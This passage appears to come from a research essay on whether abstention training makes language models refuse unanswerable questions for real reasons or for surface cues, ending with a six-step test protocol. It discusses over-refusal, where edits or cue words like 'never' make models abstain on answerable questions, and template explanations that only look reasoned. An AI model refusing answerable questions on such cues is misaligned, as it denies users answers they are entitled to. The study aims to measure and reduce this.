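Shuffling labels within groups would fix that. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, where they steered a model by pushing its activations towards refusing questions that an image can't answer. They computed one steering direction from questions labelled by whether the model had refused or answered them, and another after shuffling those labels within each category of question. Both directions therefore kept any effect of the category. The real direction raised refusals by 5 to 10 points more than the shuffled one.

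For abstention training, researchers could shuffle labels among the questions that contain a negation, and separately among those that don't. In SQuAD 2.0, 89% of the questions with "never" would still be labeled "unanswerable", but those questions would be chosen at random. A model trained on this data could learn the cue but nothing else about the missing answers. If it did as well on a test as a model trained on the correct labels, the cue would be enough to explain the score.

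### When matched pairs make things worse

Training on matched pairs seems like a natural way to remove spurious cues. In this method, called counterfactual data augmentation, someone changes an example just enough to reverse its label, and the model trains on both versions. Any feature the two versions share then no longer predicts the label.

That is also how it can fail. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, explain this with a simple linear model. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and two legitimate features each have an average of $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$. An editor reverses the label by changing only the first. The second keeps its old value under the new label, so over the combined data its average product with the label is

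$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_2) = 0.$$

The model gives the second feature no weight, as it would a spurious cue. Under the paper's assumptions, adding such pairs to the training data can be worse than adding none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

The same problem appeared in real data. RoBERTa trained on SNLI pairs that differed by inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind. It scored 55.0% on pairs that differed by a negation, compared with 69.3% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Training on more kinds of edit, without adding examples, improved accuracy on another dataset.

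The way SQuAD 2.0 was built might help to explain why models trained on it did so badly when a sentence gave no time or place at all. Crowdworkers had to write unanswerable questions for which the paragraph contained a plausible answer of the right type. Answerable and unanswerable questions therefore both came with such a phrase, so training did little to teach models to check for one.

Earlier, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on 8,300 original and edited examples with training on 8,300 ordinary ones. RoBERTa did no better on a different dataset after training on the set with edited examples, and it did worse when "and false is not true" followed every hypothesis. Joshi and He found that crowdworkers had often used negation to create contradictions, which might explain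 the worse result, because the edited data linked negation with contradiction even more strongly than the original data did.

Augmentation might work better if editors start from a known cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the word pairs that best predict each label in SNLI, then has a language model edit the premise to change the label without changing the telltale hypothesis. For abstention, an editor could keep a question containing "never" and change the passage so that it answers the question.

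UNMASK selects existing examples, rather than creating new text, so that each cue appears equally often with every label. It then retrains only the final part of the classifier on those examples. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

### Asking why the model abstained

Abstain-R1 was trained with a reward for explaining what was missing from a question, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* also graded the reasons models gave. One of its problems asks for $[(1 \otimes 2) \otimes 3] - [1 \otimes (2 \otimes 3)]$ without defining $\otimes$, which a good response would point out.

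But a model can also learn a shortcut for producing explanations. For many edited questions, "the passage does not mention" followed by a phrase from the question will match the reference explanation. Training that rewards such explanations may teach the model to fill in this template whenever it detects an edit.

The reason a model gives for refusing also depends on the prompt. Suresh and colleagues sorted responses into answers, refusals that cited missing evidence, refusals that cited safety and refusals that gave no clear reason. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it changed the category of 21% to 32% of responses, although the image and question stayed the same. But the models didn't simply repeat any reason the prompt suggested, since at most 2.4% of responses cited safety when the instruction mentioned harmful requests.

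Training made refusals more common, but also more likely to come with an attempted answer. Without any instruction, the three original models refused 14% to 35% of the unanswerable questions. After two of the four training methods, they refused 84% to 95%, but up to a third of the responses both refused and tried to answer. Scoring only the first sentence of each response would not detect these mixed responses.

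A stricter test is to supply the information cited as missing in the model's explanation. If the stated reason for abstaining is that $\otimes$ has no definition, the researcher can define $a \otimes b$ as $a^2/b$, and the model should then answer $-2/3$. If the researcher defines a different, unused symbol instead, the model should still abstain. A model that reacted to the wording would probably abstain both times, even if its explanation sounded good.

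This works only for questions that more information would fix, which rules out those that Kirichenko and colleagues class as having no known answer.

### A protocol for testing abstention training

A small research group could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Make the questions.** Use at least three generators. For each edit that removes an answer, make a similar edit that doesn't. Check every label against the source, as *CoverSynth* (2026) does by keeping an edited question only if the document collection confirms the intended failure.
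2. **Audit them.** Run the surface features on the questions, then train one classifier on the questions alone and another on simple comparisons between question and passage. Prune or rebalance where possible, and list the cues that remain.
3. **Train several models.** Train one on all the generators, one with each generator left out, and one with labels shuffled within groups that share the strongest remaining cue. Use the same number of examples for each.
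4. **Measure four abstention rates.** Test edited and unedited questions, with and without an answer in the passage. With 200 questions in each group, a 55-point effect of editing would have a margin of error of about 7 points.
5. **Use questions people really asked.** Include answerable ones that the model got right before training, so that false abstention is visible. Report each source separately, and leave out any whose examples may have been in the model's earlier training data.
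6. **Repair the questions.** For a sample of abstentions, supply the fact the model called missing, and in a second version supply an irrelevant one.

The group should decide in advance what would count as a shortcut. One reasonable rule is that editing an answerable question shouldn't raise the abstention rate by more than 5 percentage points. To check a limit that tight, the group would need either more than 200 questions in each set, edited and unedited, or the same questions in both forms so it can compare them in pairs.
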